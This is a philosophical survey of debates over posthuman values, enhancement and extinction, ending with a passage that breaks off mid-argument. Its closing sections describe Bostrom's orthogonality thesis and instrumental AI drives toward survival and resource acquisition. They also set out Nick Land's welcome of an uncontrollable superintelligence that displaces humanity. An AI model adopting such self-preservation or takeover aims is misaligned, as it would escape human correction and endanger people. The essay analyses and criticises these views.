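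This evidence becomes weaker as the life being judged gets further from any that people have lived. A healthy 90-year-old can tell us a lot about being 91 but little about being 900. Nobody can ask a posthuman what its life is like, as children can ask adults about love. Bostrom accepts that the argument is not a proof, since even the best judges alive are neither perfectly rational nor fully acquainted with what they are judging. He claims only to have made his conclusions plausible, and he has done so for long health and a better memory.

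Bostrom relies on a parable for the stranger possibilities. A tribe has always lived in a deep, narrow valley, and a sage who has climbed the ridge reports plains, forests and a sea. Bostrom argues that so large a region probably contains something valuable, and that the range of possible posthuman lives is far larger than the range of human ones. But a larger range also has room for more lives that are terrible. It makes sense for the tribe to send scouts because they can come home and describe what they found, whereas someone who has acquired new emotions and lost old attachments may be unable or unwilling to return.

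### The ideal judge

Lewis's theory makes value depend on what an idealised version of the person would judge valuable. To be perfectly acquainted with a posthuman emotion, this idealised version would have to be able to feel it, and so would already be partly posthuman. It is unclear whether they would still be the same person.

Bostrom also asks whether a person could survive becoming posthuman. He imagines an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, who turns into the composer Joseph Haydn. Bloggs would lose his memories, goals and personality, so even if Haydn had the better life, Bloggs would not be there to enjoy it. Bostrom thinks enhancement can preserve identity, and is most likely to do so if the changes add capacities without removing old ones, happen gradually and by free choice, and leave the person's memories, basic desires and relationships largely in place. He also compares becoming posthuman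 to growing up. If the standard of identity is loose enough that a child survives becoming an adult, an adult could survive becoming posthuman. On a strict standard neither survives, but that need not be a misfortune, since nobody thinks it is one for a child to grow up.

The comparison resolves the worry about survival but does not show that the later self's approval should count. Suppose a woman could either convert to a religion or remain an atheist. She would be the same person either way, and she might be glad of whichever choice she made. Lewis's theory is supposed to avoid such deadlocks by appealing to what she would want if she knew both lives fully, but that knowledge may itself change what she wants.

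Agar presses this point with the example of posthumans who have a much keener sense of smell and might come to treasure the scent of dog excrement. It does not follow that the scent is already one of our values, or that parents should alter their children to enjoy it. Bostrom could reply that the scent is a value for us only if our own dispositions would lead us to it. But nobody can tell whether an enhancement has revealed an existing disposition or installed a new one. The difference seldom matters with music lessons, because the pupil can give them up.

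Different people's ideal judges might also disagree, because the theory defines what is valuable for a particular person, and two equally well-informed people could have different values. Letting each person choose, as Bostrom proposes, is enough when adults alter only themselves, but not when choices bind others, such as altering genes that children will pass on. It is also not enough for Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk, which refers to "desirable future development", since fully informed people who disagreed about what is desirable would also disagree about which futures are catastrophes.

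How much agreement to expect is partly an empirical question. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, accepts that nearly all societies value their own survival, care for kin and some sympathy for outsiders. But he finds so much variety beyond these values, even within one country, that he doubts anyone can list universal human values in detail. Lewis's ideal conditions might remove disagreements caused by ignorance or poor reasoning, but there is no evidence that they would remove the rest.

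### Vaccari on the missing reason

In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, the philosopher Andrés Vaccari goes further and concludes that posthumanity gives nobody a reason to act. He argues that people can endorse a goal only for reasons they understand. Someone who has never tried kite-surfing can still decide to take it up because they know that it is exciting and fairly safe and that they like flying. People have no such reasons to pursue a posthuman good they cannot comprehend. Agar likewise compares Bostrom to someone who buys a house without seeing it.

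Vaccari also argues that nobody can calculate whether a posthuman society would be better, because it would result from countless decisions by people with different values. Competition could distort these decisions: if fifty people in a hundred enhance themselves to win scarce jobs, the other fifty may have to follow, and all of them end up competing on the same terms as before. Greater capacities also don't reliably make lives go better. Vaccari borrows the example of Cynthia, who uses her unusual insight into other people's feelings to sell non-existent property to pensioners, when it could have made her a fine social worker.

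His conclusion counts equally against bioconservatives who reject enhancement because they foresee an appalling posthuman future. *The discipline and the normative deficit*, a chapter on posthuman studies, similarly argues that there are no grounds for embracing or resisting any change that people do not yet understand. Vaccari would have people judge each enhancement separately, by the ordinary standards of practical ethics.

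Vaccari overstates his case when he writes that an unknown "by definition cannot be a reason". Governments have good reason to fund basic research without knowing what it will discover, because earlier research often produced things people value. A chance of something good can be a reason even when nobody can describe the good. Vaccari also classifies Lewis's theory under "absolute" values, although it makes value depend on each person's dispositions. Bostrom needs to show only that posthuman lives could be better for the people who would live them, not that they are better from every point of view.

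Vaccari is right that people cannot decide what to do next by appealing to unknown goods. The advice to explore posthuman life does not help a person choose between gills and infrared vision, or parents decide whether to alter a child. It also gives no guidance on how much danger to accept. Bostrom's formula for the launch of superintelligence requires a figure for the quality of life afterwards. People can roughly value extra years of health, but if most of the promised improvement consists of experiences that nobody can yet imagine, any number they enter is a guess.

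### Agar's case for limits

Blackford reports that Agar supports moderate enhancement, which improves abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans. But Agar rejects radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed or the 122 years that Jeanne Calment lived. He thinks people who fully understood radical enhancement would prefer to stay much as they are, so he expects Lewis's ideal judge to rule against Bostrom.

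He starts from what he calls species relativism, the view that members of one species may properly value experiences that have no value for members of another. He concludes that people should assess an enhancement by human standards rather than by how much it increases some measurable power. Radical enhancement might promote certain human values, such as long life, at the expense of others. People who no longer aged might become terrified of accidents, or drift away from the people and causes they now love.

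Bostrom's own story includes a loss of this kind. As you improve, you stop spending weekends in the pub with old friends who talk about football, and you find new friends for more serious conversation. Bostrom writes that your life gets better "by any reasonable criteria". The old friends might disagree, as might a reader who thinks loyalty to them matters more than better conversation.

Agar adds that the choice is transformative, because it changes the standards by which a person later judges it. The enhanced person may be delighted, but that does not show that the choice was right by the values they held when they made it. Blackford replies that people make such choices all the time. They have children, join the army or train as doctors, knowing that they will come to care about different things, and many of them value being open to such change. He also argues that human values need not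 include a wish to remain human, since people may dislike their limits as naturally as they love their families.

Even so, Blackford accepts part of Agar's case. A medical student can watch doctors at work and ask them what the life is like, but nobody can yet consult a radically enhanced person. Blackford therefore compares radical enhancement to a risky adventure with an unknown destination. He wants people to approach it through moderate enhancements and take stock after each. Bostrom also recommends exploring in small, careful steps, so he and Agar disagree mainly about whether the steps should ever lead far beyond the human range.

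### The bioconservative objections

*In defense of posthuman dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) identifies the loss of human dignity as bioconservatives' central fear. The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama ties dignity to "Factor X", an essential quality that all humans share and that underlies their equal rights. He fears that people who altered it might no longer count others as equals. The philosopher James Wilson answers that moral equality depends on reaching a threshold, such as being able to understand justice and pursue one's own idea of a good life, and that exceeding it earns nobody a higher status. This is a sound account of what posthumans would owe to ordinary people, but it doesn't guarantee that they would act accordingly. Blackford warns that cooperation could collapse if the two groups stopped feeling sympathy for each other.

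In *The Future of Human Nature*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that a person whose parents designed her genes may be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life. She can rebel against her upbringing, but she cannot revise her parents' decision about her genes. The objection is stronger against engineering specific talents than against engineering good health, which helps with almost any plan a child might form. In Vaccari's example, a child with engineered mathematical gifts might prefer to drink beer and watch soap operas. Habermas's argument does not apply to adults who alter themselves.

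Michael Sandel, an American political philosopher, objects to the attitude behind enhancement. He argues that a drive to master human nature leaves people less able to appreciate life as a gift they did not earn or choose. Bostrom replies that he is asking whether a posthuman life could be good, not what the desire for one reveals about a person. This reply sets Sandel's objection aside without refuting it. Blackford comes closer to answering it by observing that people can be dissatisfied with disease, frailty or human violence without despising humanity.

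### The reversal test

Some opposition to enhancement may simply reflect a preference for whatever people are used to. Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to check for this in *The Reversal Test*. They imagine a safe and affordable genetic treatment that would raise human intelligence. Suppose a critic thinks it would be bad for everyone to become somewhat more intelligent, but doesn't think it would be good for everyone to become somewhat less intelligent. The critic is then committed to the view that present intelligence is at or near a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse.

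It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level of human intelligence were optimal, because intelligence could take a wide range of values and few of them are likely to be optimal. Critics of enhancement therefore need to explain why the present level is one of them. They might point out that evolution has already balanced the benefits of larger brains against their drawbacks. But some of those drawbacks, such as the need for extra food, matter much less in a rich society than they did to our ancestors. *Reversal test*, a page on the forum LessWrong, applies the same test to lifespan. Anyone who opposes longer lives should either welcome shorter ones or have strong reasons to think that the present length is about right.

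Bostrom and Ord add a second test for critics who might still say that the change itself would be too disruptive. In this thought experiment, a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and doctors give people a permanent treatment that exactly cancels the effect. Years later the poison disappears, so intelligence will rise above its old level unless somebody acts. Few people would want to put poison back into the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that people who welcome the rise here had no good reason to oppose it in the original case. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the consequences of cognitive enhancement make a very strong case for it.

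The main objection is that preferring the status quo is not always a bias. People can value existing things for themselves, as they value an old friend or a familiar town, and refuse to exchange them for something better. Someone attached to present human ways of life could reject both increases and decreases in intelligence without thinking that the current level is optimal. The poison example does not entirely defeat this view either, because damaging people is usually worse than leaving them unimproved. But attachment to the present is not always a good enough reason to reject a change, since few people would refuse a cure for dementia on those grounds.

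Agar can accept the reversal test and keep his position. The test shows at most that a modest rise in intelligence would probably be an improvement, and he already supports modest rises. Repeating it after each rise may not justify radical enhancement, because different people would answer it each time, with values that the previous rise had helped to form. Every generation could approve its own small step, and the last could still live in a way that the first would have hated. Careful exploration could therefore end in one of Bostrom's whimpers, the gradual loss of what we value. Under Lewis's theory, whether that outcome counted as progress would depend on what the first generation would have wanted if it had been fully acquainted with the last generation's way of life. By then, only the people already living that way would be acquainted with it.

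## Posthumanist values

Bostrom ties what is good for a person to what that person would want to want if fully informed, so his case for posthuman life starts with the individual. Critical posthumanists think this is the wrong starting point, because people exist only through their relations with other people, animals, machines and places. Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a German philosopher who accepts the transhumanist label in a weak form, doubts that anyone can describe a good life that suits everybody. The British philosopher David Roden argues that nobody can judge posthuman lives until some exist. Each position also affects what its supporters can say about human extinction.

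### Value in relations

Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, describes critical posthumanism as a position that comes after humanism, not after human beings. He asks why humanists set people so far above animals and things, but he does not want to overcome or abolish humanity.

The philosopher Rosi Braidotti criticises the humanist ideal in her chapter of *Critical Posthumanism and Planetary Futures* (Banerji and Paranjape, 2016). She argues that the "Man" whom European humanists offered as a representative of everyone was white, male, urban, heterosexual and a full citizen of a recognised state. "Human" has therefore been a rank with privileges, which some people have held more fully than others. She also rejects the ranking of species that puts humans at the top. Susen (2022), in *Reflections on the (Post-)Human Condition*, says that posthumanists of her kind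 would replace it with "species egalitarianism" and "monistic vitalism", roughly the belief that all matter is one and shares in life.

The work of the American theorist Donna Haraway shows how value might be found in relations. Her "Cyborg Manifesto" of 1985 used the cyborg, part organism and part machine, to argue against fixed boundaries between humans and machines and between the sexes. She later turned to companion species, and has written about training for agility contests with her dog. The skill they acquired belongs to the pair, since neither could run the course alone. If some goods belong to a pair in this way, adding what is good for the woman to what is good for the dog leaves those goods out.

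Herbrechter concludes from such connections that people have a duty to make decisions in the interest of as many of the planet's inhabitants as possible, human and nonhuman, and to work towards justice between species. But he also argues that each body that can experience its own life is singular, though not exceptional. This singularity matters because justice can be owed only to someone who can be wronged.

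Critical posthumanists disagree about technology. Braidotti stresses its liberating potential, while Herbrechter recommends scepticism and doubts that engineers can rescue the climate. Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska expect future politics to divide into an "up" camp of proactionary transhumanists and a "down" camp of precautionary posthumanists. The label "down" suits Herbrechter better than Braidotti. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* calls it simplistic to treat this division as the only question at stake.

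### The enlarged individual

Critical posthumanists argue that transhumanists keep the humanist idea of the individual and merely give that individual greater abilities. The literary theorist Cary Wolfe criticizes Bostrom for this. According to The Frailest Thing's *Are Human Enhancement and AI Incompatible?*, Wolfe thinks Bostrom assumes that people are autonomous and rational, with minds separate from their bodies. On that assumption, a posthuman would be the same person with a better memory and a longer life.

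In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles attacks the roboticist Hans Moravec's prediction that people would transfer their minds to computers and leave their bodies behind. She traces the idea to a misuse of Claude Shannon's theory of information. Shannon defined information as a function of probabilities, for specific purposes, and others stretched the definition to cover consciousness, as if a mind were a pattern that any material could carry. While Max More has called death "the greatest evil", Hayles hopes, in a passage quoted in *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice*, for a posthuman that "recognizes and celebrates finitude as a condition of human being".

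In a later essay for Metanexus, *H-: Wrestling with Transhumanism*, Hayles complains that transhumanists write about individual transcendence and neglect the society in which it would happen. She uses science fiction to consider that society. In Nancy Kress's "Beggars in Spain", a millionaire pays to have a daughter, Leisha, who will never need to sleep. With a third more time for study, she and others like her outstrip everyone else, who come to resent them. A sleepless friend asks Leisha whether she would give money to a beggar in Spain, and then to a hundred or a thousand. If society rests on contracts that benefit both sides, the gifted owe nothing to people who have nothing to offer. Leisha eventually abandons the idea of contract for an "ecology of help", in which people also assist those who cannot repay them. Hayles calls this a modest improvement, because the help still eventually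 returns to the giver through other people.

Although a novel can expose an assumption, it cannot show how likely its events are. The complaint of neglect also fits More's early writing better than it fits the movement as a whole, since Hughes made access to enhancement central to his politics and Bostrom made it a condition of his. Blackford, writing for IEET, adds that Hayles is already well on the way to transhumanism. She accepts "technogenesis", the claim that humans and their technology have shaped each other throughout the history of the species, but she can accept that history without wanting the next change.

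Bostrom could accept most of Wolfe's charge, since he traces transhumanism to the Enlightenment. The charge becomes an objection only if the humanist picture leads him to value the wrong things. One example may be his story of gradual improvement, in which old friends are left behind in the pub. A critic who values relationships would count the end of the friendship as a loss in itself, and would also ask how the friends fared.

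### Whether extinction would be bad

Braidotti brings up extinction mainly to criticise how others talk about it. She writes that humanity now survives as a "negative category" held together by shared vulnerability and "the spectre of extinction". She distrusts the hasty "we" in such talk because people differ greatly in power and privilege. But a danger can threaten everyone even if a few people caused it, and her criticism does not make extinction acceptable. She also attacks Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for combining hopes of radical enhancement with liberal individualism. She is mistaken that the institute rejects the term "posthuman", since Bostrom, its director, had already written an essay on why he wanted to become one.

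Herbrechter comes closer to an answer. He says humans must not argue themselves out of the picture, and he rejects both human-centred and misanthropic aims. He also cites palaeontologists' observation that about 99 per cent of all species have died out, and asks why the last human species should be exempt. That figure is relevant to whether humanity will last, but it doesn't help settle whether its end would matter.

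Critical posthumanists can readily condemn a nuclear war or an engineered plague that killed everyone. Either would end billions of singular lives and every relationship between humans and other creatures. A war would probably kill many of those creatures too. Most of what Bostrom calls "bangs" are violent events of this sort, and his critics can condemn them as he does without accepting his picture of the individual.

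A peaceful extinction is harder for critical posthumanists to argue against. If people gradually stopped having children, the last generation died content, and forests and fisheries recovered, many of the planet's inhabitants would be better off, so Herbrechter's duty to serve as many of them as possible might favour this outcome. Haraway wants a smaller human population, not extinction. In *Staying with the Trouble* (2016), she recommends making kin instead of babies and imagines human numbers falling to about three billion over four centuries. Critical posthumanists can list what would disappear with the last humans, including languages, friendships, the partnership of people and dogs, and the only species able to protect the others by deflecting an asteroid. But other species would also gain a good deal, and Herbrechter and Braidotti provide no way to weigh those gains against the losses.

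Critical posthumanists also cannot easily agree with Bostrom that extinction is vastly worse than a war that kills seven people in eight. His ranking depends on adding up the lives that could fill a very long future. If value lies in the relations among beings who exist, losing those future lives does not make extinction vastly worse. Critical posthumanists could count future relationships too, but would then need to add and compare them, as Bostrom does with lives.

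Rose (2021), in *Our Posthuman Past*, doubts that posthumanists can justify their value judgements. He calls this problem a "normative deficit", because showing that the border between humans and animals is false does not give anyone a reason to care about animals. When posthumanists do give reasons, he argues, they appeal to liberty, equality and respect for others, which they took from the humanism they reject. Wolfe thinks that humanists cannot achieve their own aims, such as ending cruelty to animals, while they keep their idea of the human, but Rose thinks that dropping the humanist tradition also removes the argument for those aims. He would keep humanism and separate it from the belief that people are isolated individuals.

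The deficit is serious for anyone who rejects humanist values altogether, but Herbrechter keeps some of them. He praises humanism's moral achievements and objects to its exclusiveness, and he can extend justice to animals on the ground that they too experience their lives. But his theory of value then extends humanist ethics instead of replacing it, and under that theory human extinction is wrong largely for reasons a humanist would give.

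### Sorgner and the dispute over Nietzsche

Sorgner wants to keep enhancement but give up any single account of the good life. Sorgner (2020) says in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?* that he would not describe his aims as becoming posthuman. He supports constant self-overcoming and more money for biotechnology, and calls this a weak form of transhumanism. He has also called his position metahumanism, from the Greek "meta", which can mean both "beyond" and "between". He places himself beyond the humanist division of mind from body, and between transhumanists and critical posthumanists.

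In passages Nyholm quotes in *The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*, Sorgner defends a "radical plurality of the good". He thinks people's bodies and minds differ too much for any description of the good life to be valid for everyone, unless it is purely formal. "A good life satisfies the person who lives it" might count as formal, but "a good life includes friendship" would not. He therefore gives great weight to negative freedom, the freedom to live by one's own idea of the good without interference. Bostrom also wants individuals to choose their own enhancements, but he argues that certain capacities would make most people's lives better, a claim Sorgner thinks no one can justify.

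His idea of freedom has limits that he does not always notice. He recalls that students could once hand in handwritten essays but must now use computers, and suggests that enhancements might become compulsory in the same way without any moral problem if they were cheap, safe and useful. Yet he calls it totalitarian to impose moral enhancement on people who do not want it. People who needed an implant to keep their jobs might feel no freer than if their government had ordered it.

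Sorgner sees Friedrich Nietzsche as a forerunner of his view, because Nietzsche's Zarathustra teaches that humans are something to overcome and looks forward to the "overhuman". In his 2005 history of transhumanism, Bostrom had seen only a surface likeness between Nietzsche and transhumanism, writing that Nietzsche meant personal growth and cultural refinement in exceptional people, not change through technology. He thought transhumanists had at least as much in common with the English liberal John Stuart Mill, because they care about individual liberty and everyone's welfare. Sorgner replied in 2009 that the similarities with Nietzsche were fundamental, an argument that *Dream of Transhumanism* presents as a challenge to those who want to keep Nietzsche and transhumanism apart. Sorgner suspects that some transhumanists avoid Nietzsche because of his bad reputation.

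More sided with Sorgner in 2010, writing that Nietzsche had directly influenced transhumanist ideas, not merely that the two were similar. He said his own founding essay of 1990 had drawn on Nietzsche. According to Sorgner, More's adopted surname is a reminder to keep overcoming limits. More accepted only parts of Nietzsche's philosophy and rejected the doctrine that everything recurs eternally. His testimony is good evidence that Nietzsche influenced him and the Extropians, but it cannot show that Bostrom shares Nietzsche's values.

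Bostrom calls transhumanism a dynamic philosophy whose supporters should be willing to revise their beliefs, and Sorgner takes this as a sign of Nietzschean flexibility about values. Nyholm disagrees. He thinks Bostrom expects people to revise their beliefs about the world while staying firmly committed to critical thinking, science and self-improvement. Bostrom's dispositional theory supports Nyholm's reading. Under that theory, people may discover that they were wrong about their values, so there must be a fact about what those values are. Nietzsche, as Sorgner reads him, thinks that the values themselves change. Nyholm also wonders how transhumanism can be deeply rooted in both Mill and Darwin, as Sorgner says, and still be Nietzschean, since Nietzsche opposed Mill's utilitarianism and much of Darwin.

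The choice of intellectual ancestor affects how people should think about danger. Zarathustra despises the "last man", who has invented happiness and wants only comfort. A strict Nietzschean might therefore prefer a dangerous century that produced a few great individuals to a million safe and contented years. Bostrom would also regret permanent stagnation, but for the sake of everyone who missed a better life. Sorgner does not go as far as the strict Nietzschean, because he regards freedom and equality as achievements of the Enlightenment worth defending.

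### Nyholm on risk and values

Sven Nyholm, a philosopher then at Utrecht, thinks that Sorgner's main omission is existential risk. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human emotions evolved for life in small groups, and that people are therefore bad at handling climate change and powerful technology. They conclude that people need moral enhancement, biomedical changes that would strengthen moral feeling and behaviour. Sorgner rejects this conclusion as paternalistic. Nyholm shares his dislike of coercion, but says that Sorgner has not answered the premises of Persson and Savulescu's argument. If human psychology is unfit for modern technology, rejecting one remedy does not remove the danger. Nyholm suggests that great enthusiasm for new technology, without any attention to this problem, might itself deserve to be called the world's most dangerous idea.

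Nyholm adds that the danger does not depend on superintelligence. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, broke protocol by treating the report as a false alarm. Nyholm uses the case to show that even a simple automated system could have contributed to a nuclear war. The case also counts a little against Persson and Savulescu, since an unenhanced man's judgement averted the danger.

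According to Nyholm, Sorgner also relies on Bostrom's early, optimistic work and ignores the later warnings in *Superintelligence*. When Nyholm said this at a symposium in 2021, David Wood replied from the audience that all of Bostrom's work contains both optimism and pessimism. Bostrom's paper on existential risks came out a year before *Transhumanist Values*, which supports Wood's reply. Nyholm grants the point but answers that the optimistic essays drew more attention at first and the warnings did so later. On either account, Sorgner uses only the optimistic side of Bostrom's work.

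Nyholm's other questions concern metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. Sorgner argues that there are no unchanging values because there is no Platonic world of ideas to support them. Nyholm calls this a false dichotomy. Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn think that moral claims express practical commitments, and that someone can be committed to a principle for everyone without believing in a realm of moral objects. T. M. Scanlon thinks ethics has its own standards of argument, much as mathematics does, and needs no further foundation. Nyholm does not try to prove either view, but both show that someone who rejects Plato still has many ways to defend general values.

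A person can consistently say that knowledge and mutual respect belong to any good life while admitting that others deny it, so disagreement does not settle the matter either. Nyholm also observes that Sorgner promotes negative freedom as a value worth defending everywhere. If Sorgner can do this without appealing to Platonic ideas, it is unclear why others may not do the same for friendship or knowledge.

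Sorgner could answer the complaint about risk without giving up his pluralism. Extinction would stop everyone from pursuing any idea of the good, and a company that risked everyone's life would interfere with their freedom about as much as anyone could. But he cannot agree that declining to become posthuman would in itself be a catastrophe for humanity. If everyone had freely chosen a life that suited them, a radical pluralist would have no standard for saying that they had wasted their potential.

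### Roden's disconnection thesis

Even a pluralist assumes that people can say whether their own lives are good. Roden's *Posthuman Life* (2014) is about beings for whom that assumption might fail. He defends speculative posthumanism, the claim that technical change could turn descendants of present humans into something no longer human. He counts machines and artificial organisms as descendants, as well as children.

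Roden defines a posthuman by its independence from the "Wide Human", his term for the network of tools, domestic animals, languages and institutions that people have built over thousands of years. Under his disconnection thesis, a being is posthuman if technical change has allowed it to leave this network and pursue its own ends, or if it descends from a being that left. A 300-year-old woman with a perfect memory who still votes and argues with her neighbours is posthuman in Bostrom's sense but not in Roden's. A machine of low intelligence that repaired and copied itself without human help might be posthuman only in Roden's sense.

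This definition leaves open what posthumans would be like. Some philosophers think that every agent must share certain features with us, such as language or the ability to give reasons. If so, people could know something about posthuman values in advance. Roden finds no convincing argument for such a limit. He imagines a "hyperplastic" agent that can alter any part of its own workings. People explain one another's behavior through beliefs and desires, which usually last long enough for these explanations to be useful. If an agent could rewrite whatever lay behind a belief at any moment, such explanations might be useless for predicting what it would do next.

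Roden concludes that people cannot evaluate posthuman lives before any exist, and he takes no position on whether they would be good. He thinks both transhumanists and critical posthumanists avoid this possibility. Bostrom pictures an improved human, and Herbrechter treats posthumans mainly as figures for arguing about what it means to be human.

Rose's criticism of Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" gives Roden some support. In the letter, a posthuman tells a human how wonderful its life is, and the human cannot reply and has to take the posthuman's word. Rose asks why beings who have outgrown Mozart should have kept our ethics, when they might enjoy forms of cruelty that we cannot imagine. But he also argues that beings too different to communicate with us would be effectively invisible, and our world would go on as before. That does not follow, since we cannot communicate with viruses but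 still notice the epidemics they cause.

Roden holds that people have a moral interest in understanding what their technology might produce, and that they could satisfy it only by making posthumans or becoming posthuman themselves. This is a weak reason to go ahead, because an experiment is most useful when the experimenter can stop it or learn from it for the next one. A disconnected being no longer depends on human institutions, so people might discover their mistake when they could do nothing about it. Someone who became posthuman to find out might also never report back, unlike the scouts from Bostrom's valley.

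Taken alone, Roden's argument does not justify making posthumans, but it does not justify banning them either. If nobody can evaluate posthuman lives, nobody can show that they would be bad, or that nothing of value would be lost by preventing them.

People can still predict some of the effects a posthuman would have on them. Anything that maintains and copies itself needs energy and materials, and engineers can investigate whether it would compete with people for these resources even if they don't know what it feels or wants. If nobody can tell whether its life would be wonderful or terrible, the hope of a wonderful one is a poor reason to expose others to the danger of that competition. This favours caution about disconnection, but it doesn't count against longer lives or better memories for people who remain in the human network, because they could say how their lives were going and ask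 for the changes to stop.

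## Futurist and accelerationist values

Some admirers of technology think that struggles such as competing with machines for energy and materials produce what is valuable, though most people would see that prospect as a reason not to build the machines. Marinetti, the founder of Futurism, praised struggle for its beauty. Nick Land, a British philosopher, expects competition to produce minds that value their own growth in intelligence above everything else, and he welcomes them. The founders of effective accelerationism, a movement that began on Twitter in 2022, hope that markets and machines will carry intelligence to the stars. Many other people want fast progress simply because they expect it to cure diseases and raise incomes, and they often use the same slogans.

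### Marinetti and the love of danger

In *The Founding and Manifesto of Futurism*, Marinetti (1909) describes racing cars through the streets with his friends after a night of argument. He rolled his car into a ditch and climbed out filthy and overjoyed, and the group then announced eleven principles. They vowed to sing of "the love of danger" and declared a roaring car more beautiful than the Victory of Samothrace, the Greek statue in the Louvre. They held that beauty existed only in struggle and called war "the world's only hygiene". They also vowed to glorify "scorn for woman" and to destroy museums, libraries and academies, because Marinetti thought that worshipping the past exhausted artists who should be making something new.

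In Marinetti's manifesto, people remain in charge of the machines. He sings of the man at the wheel and wants poetry to make unknown forces bow "before man". He writes that the oldest Futurist is thirty and that in ten years younger and stronger men will throw the group away like useless manuscripts, and he adds, "we want it to happen!" But he was thinking of human artists, so this is at most a distant precursor of the wish for machines to replace humanity.

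Marinetti went further soon afterwards in an essay on "extended" or "multiplied" man, forecasting a nonhuman type built for constant speed. He wanted it to be free of affection and love, which he thought drained people's energy. Kikuchi (2022), in *Il corpo meccanizzato in Marinetti*, describes this figure as having interchangeable body parts, mechanised thoughts and a language in common with machines. In a later text that punctum books has published in English, Marinetti lists "the enthusiastic imitation of electricity and the machine" among the elements of a new beauty.

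Scholars have usually seen Marinetti's interest in machines as a rejection of humanity. Yokota questions this in *The Futurist's Perception of the Body* and traces Marinetti's art to an acute physical and spiritual sensibility. The manifesto supports Yokota, since Marinetti enjoys driving, and even crashing, with his whole body. The essay on extended man fits the usual reading better, because its new man would have lost most of the emotions that people value. Bostrom, by contrast, wants posthumans to have a greater capacity for emotion.

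Danger can be good in a limited sense. Nobody can be brave without facing some risk, and a mountaineer may reasonably prefer a hard route to a safe one. But these are reasons to accept danger for oneself, and the cyclists had not agreed to a race. Marinetti's joy also depended on surviving the crash. He urged Italy to join the First World War, and two of the most gifted Futurists, the painter Umberto Boccioni, 33, and the architect Antonio Sant'Elia, 28, died during their military service in 1916.

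An editor's note to an English edition of the manifesto says that Marinetti's nationalism led him into "a lifelong relationship with Mussolini's Fascism". He stood for election alongside Mussolini in 1919, broke with the Fascists the following year and later returned to them. In 1929 he accepted a seat in the new Royal Academy of Italy, although he had once promised to destroy academies. The manifesto's enthusiasm for fast cars does not imply fascism, and several Russian Futurists supported the Bolsheviks. Its other values are more closely connected to fascism, because someone who glorifies war and despises "utilitarian cowardice" has given up the most obvious objections to a government that wastes lives.

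Some Italian transhumanists claim Futurism as part of their heritage. Riccardo Campa, the sociologist who founded the Italian Transhumanist Association, published *Trattato di filosofia futurista* (Treatise on Futurist Philosophy) in 2012. Stefano Vaj, a lawyer and essayist, calls his position "overhumanism", a version of transhumanism that draws on Nietzsche and emphasises self-overcoming.

Anyone who takes up this heritage has to decide how much of the manifesto to keep. One can easily admire speed and invention without scorning women, since neither attitude supports the other. Struggle is harder to separate from danger. If beauty exists only in struggle, a safe posthuman society would lack it however happy its members were, and they would have a reason to preserve some dangers. If struggle is valuable only because it produces discoveries and strong characters, competition in science or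 sport might produce them just as well without risking catastrophe.

### Land and the process that grows

Nick Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Prospect's *Nick Land the alt-writer* reports that he loathed the language of human rights and human values. In a long 2012 essay, he attacked democracy, which he thought transferred resources from productive people to unproductive ones. According to Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, he looked forward to democracy's collapse, runaway economic growth and a superintelligence that nobody could control.

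Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, explains his view through feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback, correcting any change in a room's temperature. Capitalism uses positive feedback, because commerce and industry speed each other up. Land thinks this process has no purpose beyond itself. "It grows in order to grow," he writes, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

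In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed a left-wing accelerationism that would develop technology without capitalism. Land answers that capital is whatever accelerates society, so neither can exist without the other. This is true by his definition, so it is not evidence of whether a socialist economy could invent things quickly. White supremacists have also used the word "accelerationism" to mean hastening a collapse after which they hope to restore older traditions. Science and Culture Today quotes the philosopher Vincent Lê, who points out that Land has no interest in preserving any human population. Lê adds that Land finds something joyous in his forecast that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

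### The orthogonality thesis

Land's main argument for putting intelligence above human values attacks Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) defines the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* as the claim that a mind of almost any intelligence could have "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and intelligence means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis implies that an artificial mind could have all these skills to the highest degree and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

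"More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible and does not imply that every combination is equally likely or easy to build.

The orthogonality thesis also leaves open whether there are moral facts. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning. Likewise, a machine could be extremely good at achieving its goals and lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares the thesis to David Hume's claim that reason and morality are independent, but notes that Bostrom's terms are narrower and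 require fewer assumptions about ethics.

Although final goals can vary widely, Bostrom expects intelligent agents to share many intermediate ones. An AI built to count grains of sand can count more of them if it survives, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value its own existence. It also has reasons to acquire resources and become more intelligent. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had earlier described such tendencies as "basic AI drives".

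Land thinks these drives undermine the orthogonality thesis. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes the central passage of his essay "Against Orthogonality", and Jessica Taylor, in her *Book review* of Land's collection *Xenosystems*, explains how he developed the idea elsewhere. Together, the essays make roughly this argument:

1. Even defenders of the thesis accept that almost any advanced intelligence will pursue survival, efficiency, resources and creativity.
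2. "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." In other words, everything that animals want for its own sake began as a means to something else and then outgrew that role.
3. Omohundro's drives are therefore the only real purposes, and it is hopeless to look for others outside nature.
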